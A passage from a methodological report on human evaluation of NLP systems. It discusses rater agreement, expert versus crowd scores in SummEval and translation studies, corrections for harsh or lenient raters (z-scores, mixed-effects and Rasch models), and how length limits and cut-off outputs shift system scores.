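The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after their second round, in which they could see one another's scores. When one expert's score was more than two points from a colleague's and the other two were within a point of each other, that expert checked the score again. For other large gaps, all three looked again. Some of the rise probably comes from corrected slips and some from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores, and we cannot tell from the figures how much comes from each. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged the risk and asked the experts to remain critical. The three raters in *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) also discussed their ratings while re-evaluating, which raises the same problem.

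When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the expert scores and the crowd scores for each summary, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. For example, the experts gave 5.0 on every criterion to an accurate, well-written summary about a Queen's guard who slipped on a manhole cover, while the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary of the same story included the claim that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts' average for consistency dropped to 2.0, but the crowd's was still 3.4.

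Narayanan later examined what each panel's scores depended on, by calculating how much of their variance the system and the source article explained:

| Share of variance explained by | Experts | Crowd workers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system that wrote the summary | 18–34% | 0.6–1.2% | 0.9% |
| The source article | 5–23% | 11–16% | 6.2% |

The crowd's scores varied between articles, but they varied between systems no more than would be expected by chance. By the crowd's scores, the 16 systems were about equally good, while the experts' average coherence scores ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. Yet both panels were reliable by the estimates in the previous section (0.79 and 0.83 for coherence), so another crowd panel would presumably also have missed the differences between systems.

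Narayanan also had an AI model score all the summaries, and the results show that an AI rater's agreement with humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Depending on the criterion, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. The experts' averages predicted the crowd's no better than the AI rater did. Across six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

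Narayanan did not find the cause. The article being summarized explains only a modest part of the crowd's scores, so much of what the crowd workers agreed on must concern individual summaries in some way unrelated to the system or the experts' view. A clerical error that matched crowd scores to the wrong summary of the right article would produce the same pattern. The two panels also followed different procedures, because only the experts had a second round. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowd workers do poor work, and the analysis does not establish that the experts were right. It covers only one dataset because, of the 13 public resources Narayanan checked, only SummEval had two separate panels scoring the same texts in enough detail.

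### Experts and other raters

Earlier studies also found that experts and non-experts judge differently. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), Gillick and Liu found in 2010 that crowd workers judged the language of generated summaries better than the content or overall quality.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, compared crowd workers with professional translators on the same machine and human translations. In one part of the study, both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the averages for English to German:

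| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human translation P | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine system, but the crowd workers ranked two machine systems above one of the human translations, translation P. The crowd workers' scores for all ten translations differed by less than half a point. For Chinese to English, crowd workers in the official translation contest ranked a human translation below all eight machine systems, while the professionals ranked it second of ten.

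There is some reason to trust the professionals here, because a separate group of professional translators, who marked individual errors instead of giving overall scores, also ranked every human translation above every machine translation. This agreement makes the result less likely to come from one panel's habits, though all translators may share a taste for how humans translate. The comparison with crowd workers is not perfectly even, because three professionals scored each segment but only one crowd worker did. Expertise also does not always help. The contest's English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, and they ranked human translation P last of ten.

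The error-marking translators did not agree especially well with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives their pairwise agreement as 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. A researcher following Krippendorff's rule would discard both sets of scores, including the set that corrected the contest's ranking. But averages over many segments can separate systems even when raters often differ on a single segment.

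When researchers know the right answers, they can compare agreement with accuracy. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. Crowd workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In this study, the crowd workers' low agreement did reflect low accuracy.

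A simple model shows why, and when the warning fails. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question, half the true answers are yes, and each rater is right with probability a, independently of the other and equally often for both answers. Kappa is then (2a − 1)². This gives 0.06 when a is 0.62 and 0.64 when a is 0.90, both a little below the observed values. The formula also gives 0.64 when a is 0.10, because raters who are wrong nine times in ten agree as often as raters who are right nine times in ten. Kappa can therefore be used to judge accuracy only if there is other evidence that the raters are usually right.

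### Can low agreement be legitimate?

Amidei and colleagues argue that researchers expect too much agreement. In the few papers that reported it, alpha averaged 0.62 and Fleiss' kappa 0.53, so by Krippendorff's thresholds most of the data should be discarded. But people differ in education, background knowledge and ideas about language, and they can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. A researcher who keeps tightening the instructions until everyone gives the same score may be removing real differences between readers.

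They propose reporting correlation alongside agreement, to show whether raters are consistent even when their scores differ. Their best example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52, but Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures whether raters put items in the same order, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the third scored systematically higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. The 0.98 somewhat overstates their consistency, since gamma ignores ties, which are common on a four-point scale.

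In a talk at the 2021 workshop *Human Evaluation of NLP Systems (HumEval)*, Lucia Specia distinguished disagreement caused by the raters, such as through poor training or cheating, from disagreement caused by the task, such as through vague guidelines or subjectivity. She argued that subjectivity is a much harder problem. Narayanan cites work by Plank (2022) and by Nie and colleagues (2020) arguing that disagreement among raters is information rather than noise.

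Krippendorff had already objected to correlation in 1980 because it measures whether one rater's scores predict another's, while agreement requires the scores to be equal. The scores of the volunteers who gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1, 2, 3 correlate perfectly, but the volunteers mean different things by a 3. This objection matters when a researcher wants to say that a system's summaries deserve 2.9 out of 4. But in a comparison like ESALE's, where differences in severity cancel, Amidei and colleagues have the better argument.

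However, correlation is no better than agreement at showing that scores are right. In SummEval, each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the panel did not distinguish between systems.

Tolerating disagreement is also harder to justify for criteria that have a right answer, such as consistency with the source. Even after their second round of scoring, the SummEval experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which depend partly on a reader's needs and taste.

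### What happens when researchers drop disputed scores

Some researchers discard the items on which raters disagree. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, built a tool that scores code summaries partly by having an AI model rebuild the code from the summary. To test it, they chose 300 pairs of summaries, 100 for each of three criteria, and each of them independently marked the better summary in every pair. They kept only the 259 pairs on which they agreed, and the tool matched their choice on 90% of those.

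The 41 missing pairs are probably the hardest. If each had a right answer and the tool had done no better than chance on them, its overall rate would be about 84%. Some may have no right answer, so 84% is not the true figure either. The 90% measures how the tool does on clear cases, and is weak evidence of how it would do on summaries as close in quality as ESALE's and UniXcoder's.

Dropping individual scores can do more damage. Narayanan notes that two widely used datasets of rated AI responses, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, include only the three closest ratings out of as many as five for each response. In the example at the end of the previous section, a faulty summary received 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1, with the 1 coming from the only volunteer who read the code carefully and noticed the mistake. Keeping the three closest scores would leave only the 4s. Agreement would become perfect and the average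 would rise from 3.2 to 4.0, but that volunteer's score would be lost.

Keeping every score also has a drawback, because some raters do not do the work. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers, screened them in advance and offered a bonus for passing a simple attention check, but only 24% passed. Including scores from the other 76% in the average would mostly add noise.

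A test for excluding raters is safer if it does not depend on what the other raters said, as with an attention check or the planted errors in *LongEval*. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) looks for crowd workers with high agreement, which can find careful people but can also select people who share the same blind spot. A planted error has a known answer, so a rater who catches it passes even if everyone else misses it. Researchers can plant errors for criteria like consistency with the source, but for fluency or relevance, where readers can reasonably differ, only the crudest failures can be tested this way.

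## When does a harsh or lenient rater favour one system, and can that be corrected?

A harsh rater does not affect a comparison if they are equally harsh on every system and score the same share of each system's texts. The comparison becomes unfair when harsh or lenient raters score a larger share of one system's texts than another's. Researchers can prevent this by dividing each rater's work evenly across the systems, or they can try to correct the scores afterwards. Prevention is safer because a correction has to work out whether low scores come from harsh raters or bad texts, and the scores do not always contain enough information to tell.

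### How raters differ

Severity varies even among trained professionals. Freitag and colleagues gave each translator about the same amount of work and the same number of segments from each system, so the translators' average scores should have been similar, but they differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. The translators also noticed different faults. One marked relatively few accuracy errors and a lot of awkward phrasing, while another hardly used the category for awkward style.

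Raters also use the scale differently. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied raters who had all scored the same 100 or so segments on a slider from 0 to 100 for the 2022 edition of WMT, a yearly machine translation contest. Among the English-to-Japanese raters, one never scored below 52, although most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another used only 13 different values, nearly all close to the marks on the slider, while other raters used more than 40.

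*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a rater's severity can drift over time and needs monitoring, and Knowles and Lo mention growing familiarity and tiredness as causes. Suppose a rater's scores fall steadily by 0.4 points over a session. If all of system A's texts come in the first half and all of system B's in the second, A gains 0.2 points over B from the order alone. That is more than ESALE's lead of 0.16 over UniXcoder on the Java data.

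Personal preference, such as a liking for short, plain sentences, favours whichever system writes them, however evenly researchers share out the texts.

Finally, some raters barely distinguish between texts. For *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) tried out three people with medical training as raters of machine-written summaries of clinical trials. They rejected two who gave uniformly high scores, even to summaries that plainly contradicted the reference.

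### How uneven shares create a lead

Suppose systems A and B are equally good. A lenient rater gives their texts 3.5 on average, and a harsh rater gives them 2.5. Each text gets one score, and the lenient rater happens to receive 70% of A's texts and 30% of B's:

A's system score = 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 3.2

B's system score = 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.8

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but one rater scores 1 point higher than the other. If the lenient rater scores 70% of A's outputs and 30% of B's, and the harsh rater scores the rest, A leads by 0.4 points. This false lead equals the difference in severity (1 point) multiplied by the difference in shares (70% minus 30%). Even a split of 58% to 42% would produce a lead of 0.16 points.

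Scoring more texts does not help if the shares stay the same. The lead remains 0.4 but looks more certain because the chance error shrinks.

Assigning texts to raters at random helps, but a small study can still give one system a false lead. If a coin toss decides which of the two raters scores each text, and each system has 50 texts, the false lead averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.10 points. With 200 texts per system, the standard deviation is 0.05 points.

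### Having the same rater score every system

To correct for harsh or lenient raters, whoever scores one system's text for a source should also score every other system's text for that source, and all raters should do about the same amount of work. A harsh rater then lowers every system's score by the same amount, so the differences between systems don't change.

Fang and colleagues did both in the ESALE study, so severity cancels between the systems but personal preference does not. The three summaries of a snippet also appeared together in the file, so slow drift affected them about equally. *An Extractive-and-Abstractive Framework for Source Code Summarization* had each volunteer score one randomly chosen group of snippets, partly to ensure fairness. Random groups alone would not ensure it, because the protection against severity comes from having the same people score all the systems.

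This design also deals with difficult source documents. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found that in the contest's English-to-Lithuanian scores, most systems scored high on some documents and low on others. If raters score different documents for different systems, one system may do badly because it was tested on harder material.

A rater's severity can cancel out when systems are compared, as a study by Wallace and colleagues suggests. The hired doctor they kept and one of the researchers, also a doctor, scored summaries from 1 to 5 for agreement with the reference. On a check of ten medical reviews, the researcher's scores averaged 1.62 points higher, and the two raters' weighted kappa was 0.04. Yet both gave higher scores to the version of the summarization system that marked key facts in its input. The hired doctor scored it 3.46, against 2.92 for the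 version without the marks. The researcher, on a smaller sample, scored them 3.70 and 3.35, but this difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak confirmation.

A rater's severity cancels completely only if it shifts every score by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 4, a very lenient rater may give a 4 to a summary that deserves a 3, but can't give more than a 4 to one that deserves a 4. That rater's scores then show no difference between the two. This could have reduced ESALE's lead in naturalness, where all three systems averaged above 3.

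### How much the assignment matters

Riley and colleagues measured the effect of rater assignment using nearly 140,000 scores of machine translations. They used the 2022 WMT contest's translations of 181 English documents into German and Chinese. Three translators marked errors in every system's version of each document, and a formula turned their marks into a score for each segment.

The researchers compared how pairs of translators ranked the systems. They used *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of system pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means the raters agree on the order of 70% of the system pairs.

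| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Translators | 7 | 6 |
| Tau, ranking systems on one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Tau, ranking systems on all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Two translators often disagreed about which system did better on a particular document, but agreed much more once they had scored many. The English-to-Chinese translators agreed less on single documents and more overall.

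Riley and colleagues then asked how often a repeated study would confirm the first one. They simulated many studies by drawing ratings from the data under different rules for dividing the work among raters. They then compared every ordered pair of studies that followed the same rules. The second study confirmed the first if every statistically significant difference in the first pointed the same way in the second, whether or not it was significant there. Their measure, *Stable Ranking Probability*, is the share of pairs in which this happened.

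Suppose three studies compare systems A and B. The first finds A significantly better. The second puts A ahead and the third puts B ahead, neither significantly. Of the six ordered pairs of studies, only the first followed by the third fails, because the third reverses the first's significant result. Pairs that start with the second or third study cannot fail, because those studies found no significant difference to confirm. The Stable Ranking Probability is 5/6, or about 0.83.

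The measure is strict when studies compare many systems, since a single reversal makes a pair of studies fail. Riley and colleagues chose it because many of their systems differed so much that almost any study would rank them correctly, and less strict measures mostly reflected those easy cases. But a pair cannot fail if its first study finds no significant differences, so a method too weak to detect differences could score well.

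They compared three ways of grouping texts:

- no rule, so that one rater might receive more of one system's texts than another's;
- balance by system, so that each rater scored equally many texts from each system, possibly for different documents;
- the same rater for every system's version of a document.

The third way was by far the most stable. For English to German, it roughly doubled the Stable Ranking Probability compared with no rule. Balancing by system was also much better than no rule, but generally worse than the third way. Balancing by system removes the effect of a rater's general severity. The third way uses the same documents, so it also removes differences that depend on the source, such as a rater being strict about style in one subject area.

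English-to-German studies were more stable when all raters did equal work, but English-to-Chinese studies were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to rater agreement. Any one English-to-Chinese translator who scored many documents gave roughly the same ranking as another, whereas several translators who each scored a few documents added noise. They still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training. Equal shares also stop one person's preferences from deciding the result, a problem that a measure of stability alone may not reveal.

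Riley and colleagues studied expert raters marking errors in translations, and they warn that the advice may apply less to other tasks or to non-experts. They also point out that a ranking can become more stable while moving further from the truth.

### Subtracting each rater's average

When a study has already run with uneven shares, the simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average score from all of that rater's scores. In the earlier example, the lenient rater's scores all fall by 3.5 and the harsh rater's by 2.5. Both systems then average zero, which removes the false lead.

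The same correction introduces an error if the raters are equally strict and the systems differ in quality. Suppose A deserves 3.5 and B deserves 2.5, with the same 70% and 30% shares. The first rater scores mostly A's texts and averages 3.2, and the second scores mostly B's and averages 2.8. Subtracting these averages removes part of A's advantage as if it were leniency, and A's lead falls from 1.0 to 0.84.

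| Situation | True lead of A | Lead in raw scores | Lead after subtracting rater averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 point apart, systems equal, shares 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Raters equal, shares 70% and 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Raters equal, each scores only one system | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The worst case is the last row, where one rater scores only A's texts and another only B's. No formula can then distinguish a better system from a more lenient rater, because both would produce exactly the same data.

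In a fully balanced study such as ESALE, subtracting each rater's average does not change the comparison between systems, because it shifts every system's score by the same amount.

### Z-scores

Many researchers go a step further and divide by the rater's standard deviation:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means the rater scored the text one standard deviation above their own average. *ELQA* (2022), whose raters scored answers to questions about English, uses z-scores because some people give higher scores than others even when they rank systems the same way. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also uses them, following Riley and colleagues.

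Dividing by the standard deviation stops raters who use the whole scale from dominating the average. Suppose one volunteer's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and favour system A by 0.3 points, while another's have a standard deviation of 0.4 and favour system B by 0.2 points. A leads by 0.05 points in the raw average. In z-scores, the first volunteer favours A by 0.25 and the second favours B by 0.5, so B leads by 0.125 on average. Neither ranking is automatically right, because the second volunteer may be careful and reluctant to use extreme scores, or may hardly be paying attention.

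One rater in the data that Knowles and Lo studied gave all 100 scores between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Moving the slider one point changes that rater's z-score by 1.3, while a rater with a standard deviation of 25 would have to move it 32 points for the same effect. Earlier work on the method found that one point may be only six pixels on the screen, so the correction gives great weight to a movement that may be accidental.

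Z-scoring also preserves the shape of a rater's score distribution. It can align two raters who differ only in average and spread, but not a rater who gives mostly very high and very low scores with one who mostly uses the middle of the scale.

Like subtracting averages, z-scores can erase real differences when raters see texts of unequal quality. Knowles gives an example with batches of four sentences:

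| Scores in the batch | z-score of a sentence that scored 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

A sentence gets a higher z-score when it appears alongside poor translations than alongside good ones. Knowles tested whether this affected the contest's rankings by removing one system from the data and recalculating the other systems' scores. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, removing a system should not have changed the order of the others.

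| | Raters scored separate sentences, usually from all systems | Raters scored sentences in document order, usually from only some systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings that changed after removing the worst system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Rankings that changed after removing the best system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of the changes were swaps between systems with nearly equal scores, but some were larger. In the 2020 English-to-German data, Knowles lowered only the raw scores of the human translations, to imitate weaker competitors. One machine system came out significantly better than another when she divided those scores by 1.25, and significantly worse when she divided them by 2.

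Riley and colleagues found that z-scores made rankings more stable in all their comparisons, but the gain was often modest when the same rater scored every system. It was larger when raters received texts without any grouping rule or when a few raters did most of the rating. For English to German, z-scores could not make rankings from a study with uneven workloads as stable as those from a balanced one. These results are compatible with Knowles's, because a correction can make rankings more stable on average and still distort a particular one. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly.

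A safer version calculates each rater's average and standard deviation from a *calibration set*, a fixed group of texts that every rater scores, so differences in those averages must come from the raters. Knowles and Lo recommend this approach for contests where no rater can score every system. They found that raters generally used the scale on the calibration set much as they did elsewhere, though the set may not represent all the texts.

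The share of a rater's work that goes to calibration depends on how many other segments they score. The typical English-to-Chinese rater scored about 3,600 others, so a calibration set of 100 segments was under 3% of the work. The typical English-to-Japanese rater scored about 800 others, so the same set was 11%.

### Estimating severity and quality together

A better way to handle uneven shares is to estimate rater severity and system quality together. In the second row of the table on subtracting averages, each rater scored some texts from both systems and gave A's texts 1 point more than B's. A model that compares the systems within each rater's scores recovers the full 1-point lead, while subtracting each rater's average gives 0.84.

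*Mixed-effects models* do this with a sum like the one used earlier in the report for the parts of a score:

score = overall average + system's effect − rater's severity + source's effect + remainder

The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population whose severities follow a bell curve. It therefore pulls its estimate of each rater's severity towards the average, more strongly when the rater has given fewer scores. Suppose severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the remaining variation in scores has a standard deviation of 0.8. If a rater's scores average 1 point too low, the model estimates their severity as 0.80 points after ten scores and 0.98 after 100. This protects against overcorrecting a rater whose few scores were low by chance.

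Researchers can add a term for each combination of rater and system to estimate personal preference. A study with five raters gives little information about how widely preferences vary in the population, however many texts each rater scores. The basic model also assumes that each rater's severity is constant and that the steps of the scale are equal.

Researchers also use such models to check simple averages. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists judged reviews of research papers, uses one to adjust for differences between papers because some papers had more judged comments than others.

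### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have long had the same problem with examiners who mark essays. Their usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It works with the chance that a rater gives one score instead of the score just below it:

log(P₄ / P₃) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold₄

Here P₄ is the probability that the rater gives a text a 4, and P₃ is the probability of a 3. The *threshold* is the difficulty of moving from a 3 to a 4, and each of the other steps has its own threshold. The model estimates all the terms from the ratings and puts them on one scale.

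Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.0, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

Because each step between scores has its own threshold, the model does not assume that the steps are equal. It also allows for raters being unable to score beyond the ends of the scale. Some versions give each rater separate thresholds, which can help identify raters who avoid the highest and lowest scores. *VetScore* (2026) uses such a version to combine human ratings of the potential harm of claims in generated veterinary answers.

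The model still needs raters to score some of the same texts, or at least to be linked through other raters who do. Otherwise it cannot separate a rater's harshness from the quality of the texts they scored, as with the two raters who each scored only one system.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to news summary ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI models, human writers, and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. Rater 10 was severe and also kept to the middle of the scale.

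In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries. After the Rasch correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on people's preferences between summaries ranked above both of them and above the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

There are good reasons to doubt this new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so constant severity should already have largely cancelled out in the raw averages, and the reordering probably has another cause. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not get a single model covering all 19 systems to work, so they fitted a separate one for each. A rater's estimated severity could then differ from system to system, and a low opinion of a weak system can be counted as harshness,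 which raises that system's score. The separate models also need not share a zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their analysis as a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raters differ than that the corrected ranking is right.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that most versions of the many-facet Rasch model hold a rater's severity constant from one text to the next, which is unrealistic if raters are biased for or against particular texts. These versions therefore don't correct for raters' personal preferences. Letting severity vary by system removes those preferences, but may also remove some of the true difference in quality.

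The model also assumes that all the raters are measuring the same thing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits it to the SummEval ratings, combining the three experts and five crowd workers. The usual checks looked good, with an estimated reliability of 0.86 and differences between actual and predicted scores about as large as expected under the model. Yet the experts' average scores were almost uncorrelated with the crowd workers', so the combined estimate mixes two different judgements.

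*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the Rasch model to measure the severity of AI raters. It explains that, in the Rasch tradition, researchers should respond to a poor fit by asking what is wrong with the raters, the criteria or the idea of quality behind them, instead of loosening the model until it fits. The SummEval example suggests that researchers should question these things even when the fit is good.

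### When to screen raters out

*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that the basic Rasch model assumes every rater is competent and that raters differ only in how easily they give high scores. Someone who gives every text a 4 breaks that assumption, because their scores don't show which text is better. Z-scores don't help either, because the formula divides by their standard deviation, which is zero. WMT's organizers remove such raters before they calculate anything.

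In a balanced study, a rater who gives every summary the same score favours no system but shrinks the differences between them. If four volunteers give ESALE a lead of 0.20 points and a fifth gives every summary a 4, the average lead falls to 0.16. If the fifth volunteer rates a larger share of one system's summaries than another's, those 4s have the same effect as an extremely lenient rater's scores and can create a false lead.

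A long run of high scores does not prove carelessness, however. A volunteer who gave every ESALE summary a 4 for naturalness might have been nearly right. Wallace and colleagues had better grounds for rejecting their two candidates, because they checked the summaries and found high scores on ones with obvious contradictions.

Their full test is less convincing. They judged candidates by how closely they agreed with one researcher on 50 summaries. The doctor who passed reached a weighted kappa of 0.535 for factual agreement, but only 0.04 on the later check. The researcher reviewed the largest disagreements and found most of them reasonable, so the doctor had probably not become careless. The small pilot did not predict how closely the two would agree later. Choosing raters by agreement can also exclude people who differ for legitimate reasons, such as speakers of another dialect, as Knowles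 and Lo point out.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on severity and on use of the middle of the scale, so that supervisors can retrain them. This suits a testing company with hundreds of examiners. In a panel of five, somebody is always the most severe, and there is no reason to remove that rater if they score every system.

Planted errors are a fairer test of raters. WMT's organizers replace a run of words in a translation with unrelated ones and check that raters score the damaged version lower than the original. They also repeat some texts, which should get similar scores each time. Harsh and lenient raters can both pass, because neither check depends on how high their scores are overall.

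## Do cut-off endings, length and polish change scores?

Cut-off endings, length and polish can all change scores. They tend to push most raters in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error. For example, if a summary stops mid-sentence, all five members of a panel see the same broken sentence.

### How an output limit lowers a system's score

AI models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches the researcher's token limit. In the second case, the text may break off mid-sentence.

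Suppose a system was writing the comment "get backup partitions for specified node id", taken from the ESALE study, but a length limit stopped it after five words. The volunteers would see "get backup partitions for specified". Naturalness scores would fall because this is a fragment, and informativeness scores would fall because the node ID is missing. Relevance scores should fall less, since the remaining words describe the right code. Some instructions require raters to penalize such endings. For example, the definition of fluency that Fabbri and colleagues gave their raters lists fragments and missing components as faults.

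Raters can't always tell when a length limit has cut a text short. A summary cut off after the three words "get backup partitions" would look finished but vague.

A length limit lowers a system's average score by the share of its texts that are cut off multiplied by the points each one loses. If a limit cuts off 10% of a system's summaries and each loses two points, the average falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, more than ESALE's 0.16 lead over UniXcoder on the Java data. With 50 summaries per system, four cut-off ESALE summaries that lost two points each would erase that lead.

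Giving every system the same limit does not solve this, because wordy systems are more likely to reach it than brief ones. Liu and colleagues stopped all five AI models at 1,024 tokens and argued that such settings affect all the models uniformly. That is reasonable for the prompt, which was identical for all the models, but not for the limit. The limit probably mattered little in their study, since raters tended to prefer the models' summaries for coherence, which would be surprising if many had stopped mid-sentence.

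### When a cut-off ending is a real fault

A lower score is fair if people who use the system would get the same broken texts. It is a rating artefact if the researcher set a shorter length limit than the finished product would have. Running the system again with a higher limit usually shows whether the limit caused the problem. If it did, the text will now end normally. If the text keeps going, the system has a fault that would appear under any limit.

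In a recent example of the second kind, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small AI models, Granite and Qwen, to coach dental hygiene students. They limited answers to 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of the training answers. Granite never reached the limit. Qwen reached it on 24 of 200 test answers after training on 2,000 examples, and on 11 of 200 after training on the full set. In nearly all of these 35 answers, Qwen had given its feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text.

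No person scored the answers. Five AI raters did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares their average scores for the 35 cut-off answers with those for the 365 complete answers from the same two versions of Qwen:

| AI rater | Completeness, cut off / complete | Relevance, cut off / complete | Following instructions, cut off / complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 / 0.854 | 0.607 / 0.990 | 0.636 / 0.816 |
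| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914 / 0.947 | 0.979 / 0.992 | 0.693 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.892 / 0.939 | 0.629 / 0.998 | 0.629 / 0.992 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829 / 0.846 | 0.436 / 0.981 | 0.271 / 0.955 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807 / 0.781 | 0.479 / 0.988 | 0.714 / 0.991 |

With correctness and faithfulness included, the cut-off answers scored lower in 23 of 25 comparisons. One exception was a difference of 0.001. The other was GPT-6.1 Sol's completeness score, which was slightly higher for the cut-off answers. DeShong and colleagues call that a failure of the AI rater. Another explanation is that the feedback itself was already finished when the stray text began, so it could cover all the required points. The other four AI raters lowered completeness only slightly, which fits this explanation.

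This study is weak evidence of how people react to a sentence cut off by a length limit, because the penalty was largely for the stray text and 35 answers are too few to measure it precisely. But it shows how much a comparison can depend on a few such answers. Between the fully trained models, Granite had the better average in 29 of 35 comparisons (seven criteria, five AI raters), and in 26 after the researchers removed Qwen's 11 cut-off answers. Between the versions trained on 2,000 examples, Granite's leads on relevance and following instructions met the researchers' standard for support, but neither did once they removed the cut-off answers.

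### What people do with cut-off texts

There is little direct evidence from human raters. The cleanest comparison comes from *Learning Non-Autoregressive Models from Search for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022), which describes a system that writes headlines of about ten words. The researchers enforced the length limit either by deleting whatever went over or by using an algorithm that searches for the most probable headline of the permitted length. Both methods used the same underlying model, so the headlines differed only in how the limit was enforced.

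Three raters, who did not know which method had produced which headline, judged 50 samples and clearly preferred the length-controlled headlines (p < 0.01). Automatic scores barely differed. The sum of three ROUGE scores was 64.30 for the length-controlled headlines and 63.68 for the cut ones, and the cut headlines scored slightly higher on one of the three. We can't tell from the raters' preferences how many points a cut-off ending would lose on a rating scale. The effect may also be smaller for longer summaries, since a few missing words are a large part of a headline.

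Hard length limits have a long history in this field. The Document Understanding Conferences, a series of shared tests for summarization systems, set fixed lengths, and researchers who use the 2004 test data still compare their systems with a baseline that copies the first 75 characters of each article, which will often stop mid-sentence. But we can't tell from a length limit how many points raters took off for cut-off endings, and no study of code summaries appears to have measured that either.

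Researchers instead deal with cut-offs in their own ways. In *GenAudit* (2024), a study of factual errors, two professional proofreaders marked sentences cut off by the length limit as invalid, and the researchers excluded those sentences. That suits a count of false statements, since half a sentence may be neither true nor false. It would be too generous in a study of overall quality, because a system would not be penalized for leaving its last sentence unfinished. In *Decision-Focused Summarization* (2021), a study of restaurant reviews, the researchers ended each summary after the sentence that took it past 50 tokens, so the systems' summaries were similar in length.

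Other studies don't report enough to show whether length limits affected scores. In *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2018) limited their summaries to a length of 120 and asked people to score readability. They don't report how many summaries reached the limit. They also took the outputs of three rival systems from other researchers, who may have used different limits.

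### Checking for cut-offs

The simplest check is to record whether each text ended because the model finished or because it hit the length limit, which the software running the model can usually report. Researchers who have only the texts can look for ones that are exactly the maximum length. They can then report each system's cut-off rate and calculate its score with and without the cut-off texts.

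How they leave texts out matters. Suppose systems A and B are equally good. Both deserve 3 on 45 short pieces of code and 2 on five long ones, an average of 2.9. The limit cuts off B's summaries of the five long pieces, and each loses two points:

| What the researchers do | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every summary | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| Drop only B's cut-off summaries | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Drop the five long pieces for both systems | 3.00 | 3.00 |
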